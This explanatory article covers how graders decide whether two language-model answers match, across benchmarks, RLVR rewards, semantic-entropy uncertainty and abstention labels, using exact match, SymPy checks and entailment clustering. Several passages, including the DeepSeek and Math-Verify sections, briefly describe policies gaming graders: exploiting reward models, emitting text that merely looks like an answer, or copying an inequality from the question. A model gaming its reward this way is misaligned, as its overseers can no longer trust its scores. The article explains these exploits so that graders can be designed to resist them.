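# Judging Whether Two Answers Are the Same When Grading and Rewarding Language Models

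## What counts as the same answer, and where the judgment is made

A language model answers in free text, so it can word the same answer in many ways. Any system that grades these answers, trains the model on them, or uses them to estimate the model's uncertainty must determine which wordings count as the same answer. Software usually does this because benchmarks and training runs produce far more text than people could read.

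A model might give any of five replies to the question "Who wrote *1984*?": "George Orwell"; "Eric Arthur Blair"; "George Orwell wrote it, and it came out in 1949"; "Aldous Huxley"; and "I don't know". If the stored answer, called the *reference answer*, is "George Orwell", a program that compares whole strings finds one match, while a reader who knows that Blair was Orwell's real name finds three. The reply with the date adds a fact the question didn't ask for, and someone has to decide whether such additions matter, especially when they are false. "I don't know" doesn't match the reference answer either, but unlike "Aldous Huxley", it doesn't name the wrong author.

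A *grader* is whatever decides whether an output is correct. An *answer checker* is a grader that follows written rules for string matching, numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. A *model judge* is a language model asked whether an output is correct. It is reference-based if it sees the reference answer and reference-free if it does not. A *trained verifier* is a model trained specifically to decide whether an output matches a reference answer.

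### Four places where the decision is made

Benchmarks are the most familiar case. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. A model judge reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then grades the reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A correct reply fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it, but it may hedge. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, the judge is told to accept a reply saying that most people would answer Malia and Sasha, but to reject one that offers that pair among several guesses.

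*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a fourth grade, "partially correct". Its main score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions. Partially correct answers count as zero, and so do *abstentions*, replies such as "I don't know" that give no answer. Changing a grade from "partially correct" to "incorrect" therefore lowers the score as much as changing one from "correct" to "partially correct".

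The verdict can also serve as a training signal. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model answers a question, a grader checks the answer, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, keeps the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but puts a verification function in place of the reward model, the component that scores responses in that older method. The model in training is the *policy*. A common RLVR algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy produces a group of G responses, each response gets a reward r, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for each:

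$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as a test called `is_equivalent`, which compares the reference answer with the response and returns 1 or 0, so the whole training signal depends on that comparison.

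One wrong verdict can change the advantage of every response in a group. Suppose the four responses are "George Orwell", "Eric Arthur Blair" and "Aldous Huxley" twice. Correct verdicts give rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 and advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1. A strict string match gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages become +1.73 for "George Orwell" and −0.58 for each of the others. Training then pushes the policy away from Orwell's real name as strongly as from "Aldous Huxley". The advantages of the correctly graded responses change too, because all four share a mean and standard deviation. If the grader had rejected all four, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

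Uncertainty estimates instead require comparing a model's outputs with each other, by asking the same question many times and measuring how often the answers agree. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues asked models each question 100 times, grouped the answers by string match, and found that accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer. But if a model answers "George Orwell" 50 times and "Eric Arthur Blair" 50 times, the frequency of its top answer is 50% under string matching and 100% when answers are grouped by meaning. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that splitting one answer across several groups makes confidence look too low, while merging different answers makes it look too high. Semantic entropy, an uncertainty score discussed in later sections, depends on this kind of grouping.

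Some systems use the same check to group sampled answers and to compare final answers with the reference. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) does this for mathematics problems. A fault in such a check would distort both the uncertainty score and the record of right and wrong answers that researchers use to test that score.

Labels for abstention are the least visible of the four uses. To teach a model to say "I don't know", a developer first has to find out what the model doesn't know. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 responses to each training question. If none was correct, they treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge, and for some of the training methods they compared, they made "I don't know" the new reference answer. If the grader was strict enough to reject "Eric Arthur Blair" as the author of *1984*, a model that always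 gave that name would learn to say that it doesn't know who wrote the book.

This labeling rule is also fragile in the other direction, since a question stays labeled "known" if the grader accepts even one wrong answer. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, each independently, the chance that it accepts at least one of 256 is about 92%. The true figure would usually be lower because real errors are unlikely to be independent (a model tends to repeat its wrong answers, and a rule treats identical strings identically). Still, a 1% error rate that would barely change a benchmark score could make many of these labels wrong.

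### Why sameness is hard to define

Whether two answers are the same depends on the question, so no fixed list of synonyms would settle these cases. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) gives "nuclear weapon" and "atomic bomb" as equivalent answers that exact string matching fails to equate. They are equivalent for a question about Hiroshima, but not for one about the hydrogen bomb, which is a nuclear weapon though not an atomic bomb in the usual narrow sense.

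In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) found the same dependence in questions about short passages of text. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most. Sometimes the passage matters too. "Queen Bees" matches "women" as an answer about who Nikola Tesla thought would run the future world, but only because Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor.

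Sameness can also be one-sided. Bulian and colleagues, who went on to collect human ratings on this basis, call a second answer good in place of a first if it meets two conditions, both judged in light of the question and the passage:

- It contains at least the relevant information in the first answer.
- It adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

A candidate answer that improves on the reference therefore gets full credit. One reference answer for why Warsaw has so many plant species is "location", and a candidate that adds that the city is on the border of several large floral regions is better. If the two were swapped, the candidate would leave out information. For the same reason, "rain" cannot replace "infrequent rain" as a description of the weather in Southern California.

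By contrast, the grading instructions in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) include a loosely worded rule that gives only partial credit to an answer with more detail than the reference answer.

Rules for numbers can also give different results depending on which answer is the reference. The SimpleQA instructions require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so 115k and 124k both match a reference of 120k, while 113k does not. But an answer of 120k doesn't match a reference of 124k. Such rules can be hard to apply, even for the people who write them. The same instructions accept "1.75" for a reference of "1.73 m", in an example meant to show that the unit can be left out, although 1.75 is wrong under the rule about significant figures.

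A one-sided test, whose result can change when the two answers are swapped, causes little trouble in grading because the reference answer has a fixed role. It is harder to use in grouping, where neither of the two sampled answers is the reference. A grouping method needs either a test that gives the same result in both directions or a rule for which answer comes first.

Correct answers can also differ in their level of detail. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" are both correct answers to the question of where Barack Obama was born, but whether they count as the same answer depends on whether the questioner wanted a city or a state. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) examined 493 answers that people accepted but exact matching had missed. Differences in detail accounted for 15% of them.

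Wei, Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by making questions more specific. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so their question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company". Jackson and colleagues also specify the format they want, and they grade near misses as partially correct. For example, "25" is partially correct if the question asked for one decimal place and the reference answer is 24.8.

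Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, instead store several reference answers in order of detail. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the list could run from the Barbican Centre to London to the UK. A match at any level counts as accurate. A separate informativeness score starts at 1 for the most detailed level and shrinks exponentially with each coarser one, at a rate the evaluator chooses. They illustrate why this matters by asking ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born. Its sampled responses included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958, while the correct date is December 1, 1958. These are three different wrong answers when compared by day, but the same correct answer when compared by year.

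The last difficulty is that matching need not be transitive: A can match B, and B can match C, without A matching C. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) documents that one of four answer checkers allows a tolerance of 0.01% of the reference, so 10,001 passes for 10,000. By the same rule, 10,002 passes for 10,001 but not for 10,000.

For grading, the practical risk is that the tolerance accepts a wrong whole number. For grouping, there may be no single correct set of groups, because the tolerance is not transitive. Suppose a program compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. If 100 arrives first, the program puts 100.9 with it and starts a second group for 101.8. If 100.9 arrives first, the program puts all three in one group. The measured disagreement therefore depends on the order in which the same answers arrive.

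Comparisons of meaning have the same problem. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) notes that equivalence of meaning is transitive in principle, but that its test makes some errors and sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the groups are not strictly unique. Inspecting the outputs revealed no noticeable problem in practice. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) explicitly assumes transitivity because comparing each new answer with one representative per group takes much less computation than comparing every pair.

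### Wrong verdicts and wrong references

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong, which is a *false rejection*, or mark a wrong answer correct, which is a *false acceptance*. The rate of false rejections among correct answers is ρ−, and the rate of false acceptances among wrong answers is ρ+. If the reference answer is "George Orwell", rejecting "Eric Arthur Blair" is a false rejection. The loose form of exact match that Badshah and Sajjad used as a baseline passes any response that contains the reference answer, so it would falsely accept "Aldous Huxley, not George Orwell".

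Because the two rates have different denominators, their effect depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer (ρ− = 0) and 5% of wrong ones (ρ+ = 5%), and the model answers one question in ten correctly. Out of 1,000 responses, the grader accepts all 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the accepted responses are wrong. If the model were right nine times in ten, about half a percent of the accepted responses would be wrong.

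Computing either rate requires knowing which answers are correct, but a reference answer only records what someone believed, and it may be false or incomplete. Kamalloo and colleagues found a benchmark question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico whose reference answer was "K'iche", a Maya people who live mostly in Guatemala. The correct answer was "Mestizos". For a question about an earlier name of Beijing, the same benchmark listed "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also correct.

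A grader that rejects "Mestizos" here has compared the two answers correctly, but its verdict is still wrong. This is why *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, lists wrong or incomplete references as a source of error separate from the grader itself. A better answer checker would not help. A model judge with its own knowledge of Mexico might, but only by departing from its task. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), the judge's task is to match the reference whether or not it is true, and its instructions warn that the reference may differ from what the judge knows.

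In an audit of SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the model judge marked 56 of those answers incorrect. Manual inspection showed that the judge had wrongly rejected 15 of them. Another 13 were the person's mistakes, such as giving only a year when the question asked for a month and year. The remaining 28 came from faults in the data: ambiguous questions, reputable sources that disagreed, or more than one correct answer. The audit covered only answers the judge had rejected, so it cannot measure how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

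In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions and fixed much of this. They corrected reference answers, removed questions whose sources pointed to different answers, and fixed dates that were too specific or not specific enough. They also replaced the rule about significant figures with an explicit range of acceptable answers for numeric questions. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the reference is 33.7738 and anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is acceptable. The set still had 1,073 questions when they introduced these ranges. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on those questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4% after the reference answers were changed, although the questions stayed the same.

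## Comparing answers by rule: exact match, normalization and symbolic checks

A model may reason for thousands of words before it reaches "42", while the reference answer is only "42". An answer checker therefore has to extract the final answer from the response, convert it to a standard form, and compare the result with the reference. An error in any of these steps can produce a wrong verdict, and you can't tell from the verdict alone which step failed.

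### Finding the answer in the response

Most extraction programs try a list of search patterns in order, from explicit to vague. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) lists four for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The program looks for a number after a row of hash signs, then inside `\boxed{}` (a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a formula), then after "the answer is". If all of these fail, it takes the last number in the response.

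The last-number rule assumes that a response ends with its conclusion, as the physical reasoning benchmark *QuantiPhy* (2025) states. It would extract 3 from "The total is 42 dollars, split among 3 people". Similarly, the standard grading code for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with options A to J, falls back on the last free-standing capital letter in that range, according to *ABCD* (2026). A response that ends "I am not sure" would therefore count as a choice of option I. How often such errors occur depends on how models write. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) also falls back on bare numbers and expressions in mathematical answers, and manual inspection of each item found no errors of this kind.

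A low rate of failed extractions is weak evidence that extraction works. *In LLM Reasoning* reports a rate below 0.1% on GSM8K, but a rule that extracts the last number will return one from any response that contains a digit, whether or not that number is the answer.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes an evaluation that wrongly made a trained model look broken. The model often used up its limit of 512 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on reasoning before it reached the boxed answer, and a fallback pattern extracted an intermediate number instead. Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, turned off the model's separate reasoning mode and accepted only boxed answers. The trained model then scored 90.5% and the original model 89.5%, a difference well within the noise for 200 questions, so training had done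 little harm or good.

Verma advises against guessing which text is the answer. The extractor in the book returns an answer only if the response contains exactly one box, and treats everything else as unparseable. This rejects some correct responses, such as one that also boxes an intermediate result. Verma accepts these rejections because if the extractor guesses, a policy can exploit it by producing text that only looks like an answer.

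With a strict extractor, the score depends partly on whether the model follows the required format. On MATH, a set of competition problems, *In LLM Reasoning* attributes most extraction failures to a missing box around the final answer and few to the software that parses formulas. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records wrong answers, extraction failures, and crashed or timed-out requests separately, although all three count as incorrect in the accuracy figure.

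The choice of checker can have a large effect on a public ranking. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose mathematics test required each response to end "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models with a new checker. Scores on the 1,324 problems rose by 4.66 points on average, and the order of the top 20 models changed. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because they usually put their answers in boxes, which the old program couldn't extract.

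The new checker also changed parsing and comparison, so the average gain doesn't measure the effect of extraction alone. A higher score doesn't prove that a checker is better either, since one that accepted every answer would give every model 100%. The examples Hugging Face published are stronger evidence. In one, the response ended with a boxed 5 followed by the word "cars", and the old program extracted nothing.

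### Exact match, normalization and word overlap

The simplest test for a short text answer is *exact match*, which checks whether it is identical to the reference answer. Most programs first *normalize* both strings so that a capital letter or a final period doesn't affect the result. The usual method comes from the scoring script for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. The copy that Hugging Face hosts converts the text to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. If a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the best score. Each SQuAD test question has three reference answers from different crowd workers, and according to a Stanford course handout, the three don't always agree.

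Deleting characters from an answer assumes that they carry no meaning. The SQuAD script turns "3.5" into "35", "-5" into "5", and "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis", because it removes the "A" as an article. These deletions matter little for the names and phrases that make up most SQuAD answers, but they matter when someone reuses the script on a benchmark full of measurements. Raschka recommends choosing normalization rules that suit the task and settling on them before seeing a model's mistakes. A developer who adds rules afterwards will tend to correct the rejections that hurt their own model.

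Some checkers also accept small spelling differences. *EffGen* (2026), a system for building agents from small language models, grades short factual answers by exact match after normalization, then also accepts any answer within an edit distance of two, meaning that at most two single-character changes turn it into the reference answer. Factual benchmarks ask for many dates, and any two four-digit years that share their first two digits are within this distance, so the rule accepts "1949" when the reference answer is "1984".

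*Containment* matching allows for answers longer than the reference. The version in llmp, a Python library, accepts a pair if either normalized string contains the other. The correct answer "George Orwell wrote it, and it came out in 1949" now passes, but so does any wrong answer that mentions the reference. "George" passes too, because the test works in both directions. The test also compares characters, not whole words, so the answer "female" matches the reference "male".

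*Token F1* gives partial credit according to the number of shared words. (Tokens here are simply the words left after normalization.) If the output has $n_p$ words, the reference has $n_r$, and they share $c$, counting repeats, then

$$P=\frac{c}{n_p},\qquad R=\frac{c}{n_r},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2c}{n_p+n_r}$$

Precision, P, is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. Suppose the output is "the British author George Orwell" and the reference is "George Orwell". Normalization removes "the", which leaves four words in the output, including both words of the reference. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. If the output is "The capital of France is Madrid" and the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", each has five words after normalization and they share four, so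 F1 is 0.8. The wrong answer scores higher than the correct one because the formula gives "of" the same weight as "Paris".

*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a correct answer and an inadequate one that get the same score. "Joseph Biden" is acceptable when the reference answer is "Joe Biden", but "2021" is too vague when the reference is "Jan 20, 2021".

| Output | Reference answer | Shared words | F1 | Acceptable? |
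|---|---|---|---|---|
| the British author George Orwell | George Orwell | 2 | 0.67 | yes |
| The capital of France is Madrid | The capital of France is Paris | 4 | 0.80 | no |
| Eric Arthur Blair | George Orwell | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Joseph Biden | Joe Biden | 1 | 0.50 | yes |
| 2021 | Jan 20, 2021 | 1 | 0.50 | no |

No single cut-off sorts these five correctly. Li and colleagues borrowed rules from trivia competitions, for example that well-known aliases are acceptable and that dates must be exact, and trained a small classifier to predict which rule applies and how much overlap to require. The classifier is therefore a trained verifier, though it takes very little compute. Overlap still can't separate "Joseph Biden" from "John Biden", since both score 0.5, so they had to add examples of common aliases to the training data. They also surveyed 11 papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering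 models, and ten of them graded answers with exact match or F1.

### Comparing numbers and formulas

Mathematical answers suit rules better, because arithmetic and algebra settle whether 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are the same. The program has to compare values instead of characters, and for that it needs to turn LaTeX into a mathematical object. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the checker behind the leaderboard's new scores, converts both answers to expressions in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. It then tries a series of tests:

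1. Are the normalized strings identical, or do the expressions have the same structure, as *a + b* and *b + a* do?
2. If both are numbers, do they agree to a set precision?
3. Does the difference between them simplify to zero?
4. If they are sets, intervals, matrices or inequalities, do the rules for that type of object make them equal?

The third test is needed because SymPy's `==` operator compares only structure, so it treats (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 as different. The SymPy tutorial therefore advises subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying, which gives 0 here.

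Choosing a numerical tolerance takes judgment. An absolute tolerance accepts a prediction p for a reference r if |p − r| is below some fixed ε, while a relative tolerance accepts it if |p − r| is below ε|r|. EffGen rounds to two decimals and uses an absolute tolerance of 0.01, so it would accept 0.004 for 0.001, which is four times the correct value. A relative tolerance avoids this error but can accept wrong answers when the numbers are large whole numbers, such as the 10,001 that passed for 10,000 in Xin's audit. With no tolerance, a checker would reject 0.333333 for 1/3. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, which packages Math-Verify for use in other software, rounds to six decimals by default, so it accepts 0.333333 but not 0.33. Whether 0.33 should pass depends on whether the question asked for an exact value, and these checkers don't read the question.

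Notation can also be ambiguous. The string "(1, 2)" may mean a point in the plane or all the numbers between 1 and 2. Order matters in a pair of coordinates but not in a set, so HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* has an option to ignore order when comparing sets.

Units are harder still. Math-Verify reads "10 cm" as 10, so a response that leaves out the unit can still match, but a checker that drops units altogether also equates 10 cm with 10 m. Recognizing equal quantities in different units requires conversion. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equivalent answers that rules tend to miss. It also pairs 0.5π with 90°, which are equal only if 0.5π is an angle in radians.

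Math-Verify's result sometimes depends on which of two answers is the reference, and in one case this is deliberate. If a question asks the model to solve an inequality and the reference answer is the interval (1, 2), the checker rejects "1 < x < 2", although the two describe the same numbers. It accepts the interval when the inequality is the reference. Hugging Face explains that the rejection stops a policy from earning rewards by copying the inequality out of the question without solving it. But the same rule wrongly rejects the answer of a model that solves a harder inequality and writes the solution as "1 < x < 2", unless the developer changes the setting.

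Simplification can take a long time, so checkers impose a time limit. CAMEL-AI's default is 30 seconds, while Xin allowed five seconds. An expression that takes ten seconds to simplify could therefore pass under CAMEL-AI's limit and fail under Xin's.

Better software can't remove the problem entirely. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero everywhere. The class consists of expressions built from rational numbers, π, ln 2 and a variable using addition, multiplication, composition, and the exponential, sine and absolute-value functions. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so no algorithm can decide equality for every pair in this class. Much of the difficulty comes from sine. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, formulas with sine can encode whether a polynomial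 equation has whole-number solutions, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation.

Typical benchmark answers are far simpler than Richardson's expressions. A program can always compare two polynomials by expanding them and matching coefficients, and SymPy's tutorial describes the simplification method as fallible in general but good for most common expressions. In practice, a checker that runs out of time or cannot simplify the difference between two answers to zero usually returns "not equal", so the theoretical limit leads to occasional false rejections of unusual forms. Ordinary text handling can also cause false rejections. Xin found that some checkers reject a correct answer because of a trailing period.

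### The case for rules as rewards

The argument for rules became more important once developers began using the results to train models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards alone. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, known as *reward hacking*, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes rule-based validation as resistant to manipulation. Raschka favors automated checks for more practical reasons, because they are reproducible, inexpensive and easy to audit.

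Rule-based checks take little compute, which matters when a training run has to grade millions of responses. Their verdicts are reproducible only if researchers fix the software version, settings and time limit. According to Math-Verify's release notes on GitHub, version 0.6.2 changed how the parsing time limit applies and fixed a fault in reading decimals written with a comma, such as "0,5", so the same response could get a different verdict after such an update.

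Anyone can trace why a rule-based program rejected an answer. People also copy the rules freely. According to the opening comment in a Hugging Face copy of a grader for the Qwen2.5-Math models, most of the grader's logic comes from the code released with MATH, and it also borrows from four other projects. Shared code makes scores easier to compare, but a mistake in the original can spread to every project that copies it.

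The claim that rules are hard to game has reasonable support. Persuasive wording has no effect on a string comparison, and a wrong answer passes only if it falls within a tolerance or a gap in the rules. When Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers against labels from GPT-4o, over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, though the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average. However, the responses came from models that had not been trained against these checkers, so a policy might still find a loophole over thousands of training steps. Math-Verify treats inequalities as it does because its developers foresaw one such loophole.

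A grader can need different settings for evaluation and training. By default, Math-Verify repairs common LaTeX typing errors, such as "frac13" for 1/3. Hugging Face recommends turning the repair off when the verdict is used as a reward, so that the policy learns to write valid LaTeX. An answer with such an error would then count as correct on a benchmark that uses the default but wrong in training.

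Many developers also reward format. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the total reward is the sum of a correctness term and a format term. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training weighted the two equally, and its format term rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between designated tags. Under GRPO, the format term affects learning only while some responses in a group break the format. Once all of them follow it, the term adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

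### Restricting the format, and what that leaves out

Designers can avoid many of these difficulties by controlling the format of answers. DeepSeek chose mathematics problems with definite results and required the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box. Multiple-choice questions reduce the answer to a letter. EffGen reads lists as Python lists and compares them element by element. For puzzles with many solutions, it tests the solution directly instead of comparing it with a reference answer. In N-Queens, it checks that no queen attacks another.

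Rule-based comparison works only where there is a short, checkable result, which proofs, explanations and essays lack. The DeepSeek-V3 report describes using a reward model for such cases. The model checks whether a response matches a free-form reference answer, and it scores creative writing without a reference. DeepSeek-R1-Zero performed less well at writing and open-domain question answering, which DeepSeek attributes to the narrow focus of its rule-based training. DeepSeek used reward models again for general tasks when training the full DeepSeek-R1.

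Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that, even within mathematics, strict rules tilt training toward problems whose answers are easy to check. A checker may reject every response to a question whose answer takes an awkward form, and a model trained with GRPO then learns nothing from that question. They tested three rule-based checkers on responses to 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to verify. The checkers accepted at most 1.6% of the wrong answers, but the strictest accepted only 10% of the correct ones and the best 68%.

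## Comparing answers by meaning: entailment clusters, embeddings and model judges

"Eric Arthur Blair" and "George Orwell" have no word in common, so no normalization rule or overlap score will match them. A program needs some knowledge of the world to tell that they name the same man, and it usually gets that knowledge from a trained model. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe three ways to use such a model. A classifier can test whether each answer implies the other, a language model can judge whether they are equivalent, or an encoder can turn both into vectors so the program can measure how close they are.

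Grading takes one such comparison. Estimating uncertainty takes many, and the program must then reduce all the results to one number. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, separate these two jobs. An *operator* s scores each pair of answers, either as yes or no or on a scale, and an *aggregator* F turns the table of scores into a single uncertainty score U. For a question x and sampled answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$,

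$$S_{ij}=s(y_i,y_j\mid x),\qquad U=F(S)$$

Most research in this area has proposed new aggregators but compared answers with an operator borrowed from a model built for another task. Hoche and colleagues argue that the operator is the weaker of the two.

### Grouping answers by entailment

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A *natural language inference* (NLI) classifier detects this by labeling an ordered pair of texts "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". *Semantic Uncertainty* treats two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction isn't enough, because "George Orwell, in 1949" entails "George Orwell" but not vice versa. "Paris" alone can't be true or false, so the program attaches the question to each answer before running the classifier.

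The grouping procedure, *bidirectional entailment clustering*, works as follows:

1. Sample N answers to the same question.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of an existing group, running the classifier in both directions.
4. If both results are "entailment", add the answer to that group. If not, try the next group, and open a new one if none fits.
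5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every answer is in a group.

*Semantic Uncertainty* used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model fine-tuned for NLI. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question and mostly used GPT-3.5 as the classifier. They gave it the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first entails the second.

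The strict two-way test can separate answers that most people would treat as the same. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the test put the answers in separate groups and the model looked uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues say the difference probably didn't matter in that context.

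For short factual claims they used a looser test, which matches two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. With this test, the groups can depend on the order of the samples. For example, if the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", and "1998" comes first, both dates match it and all three answers form one group. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" is grouped with it, but "3 March 1998" contradicts the group's first member and is put in a second group. The strict test avoids this problem unless the classifier makes a mistake.

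One remedy is to compare every pair of answers before forming any groups. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, prompts a language model to judge whether each pair is equivalent, then builds a network by linking the pairs judged equivalent. The method allows for mistakes by assuming that the model links two equivalent texts with probability p and two different texts with probability q. Spectral clustering, a standard method for finding densely linked parts of a network, then divides the texts into K groups. The user must supply K or estimate it from the data.

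Liu proves that as the number of texts grows, the entropy computed from these groups converges, under certain conditions, to the value that perfect grouping would give. The proof assumes that each verdict is an independent draw. If a judge never recognized "Eric Arthur Blair" as Orwell, it would misjudge every pair of answers that used those two names, and more samples wouldn't help. Ten or twenty answers is also a small sample for a result that describes what happens as the number of texts grows.

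### Semantic entropy

Once the answers are in groups, semantic entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over them. The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings s in it:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x),\qquad SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x)$$

The probability of a wording is the product of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Nobody can list every wording a model might produce, so the program uses only the sampled ones and rescales the group probabilities to add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues also propose a discrete version that ignores token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group. They needed it for GPT-4, which didn't provide token probabilities at the time.

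Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *1984*?" ten times, with these results:

| Wording | Times sampled | Model's probability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Orwell | 4 | 0.40 | Orwell |
| It was George Orwell | 2 | 0.16 | Orwell |
| Eric Arthur Blair | 1 | 0.04 | Orwell |
| Aldous Huxley | 2 | 0.16 | Huxley |
| H. G. Wells | 1 | 0.04 | Wells |

For the discrete version, the group shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms,

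$$SE=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80$$

In the probability-weighted version, the groups have probabilities of 0.60, 0.16 and 0.04. These add up to only 0.80 because the rest belongs to wordings that weren't sampled. Dividing each by 0.80 gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, for an entropy of about 0.69. The discrete version would have given 1.47 if the program had treated each of the five wordings as a separate answer. Discrete entropy here can range from 0, when all ten answers are in one group, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when each is in its own group.

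How the calculation handles answer length and weights the groups can change the result considerably. Long answers have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so researchers often replace the product of token probabilities with an average per token. Farquhar and colleagues found that this helped in preliminary experiments, though they say it has little theoretical justification. The estimator in *Semantic Uncertainty* averages −log p over the groups with equal weight, while the 2024 version weights each group by its probability. For groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the equally weighted average is 1.20, while the probability-weighted average, which is the entropy, is 0.33.

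Farquhar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the score predicts errors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and entropy computed without grouping averaged 0.691.

However, samples can agree and still be wrong. A model that wrongly answered "Aldous Huxley" ten times would have a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

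Abstentions cause a similar difficulty. Ten replies of "I don't know" mean the same thing, so they would form one group and make the model look completely certain. GPT-4 often declined to answer questions about little-known people, so Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

Those questions came from biographies, which contain too many claims to compare whole. Two correct biographies may mention different facts. The researchers had a language model split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question, added the original claim, computed the semantic entropy, and averaged it over the questions. They report that poorly targeted questions were the main source of errors.

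### Scores that never draw groups

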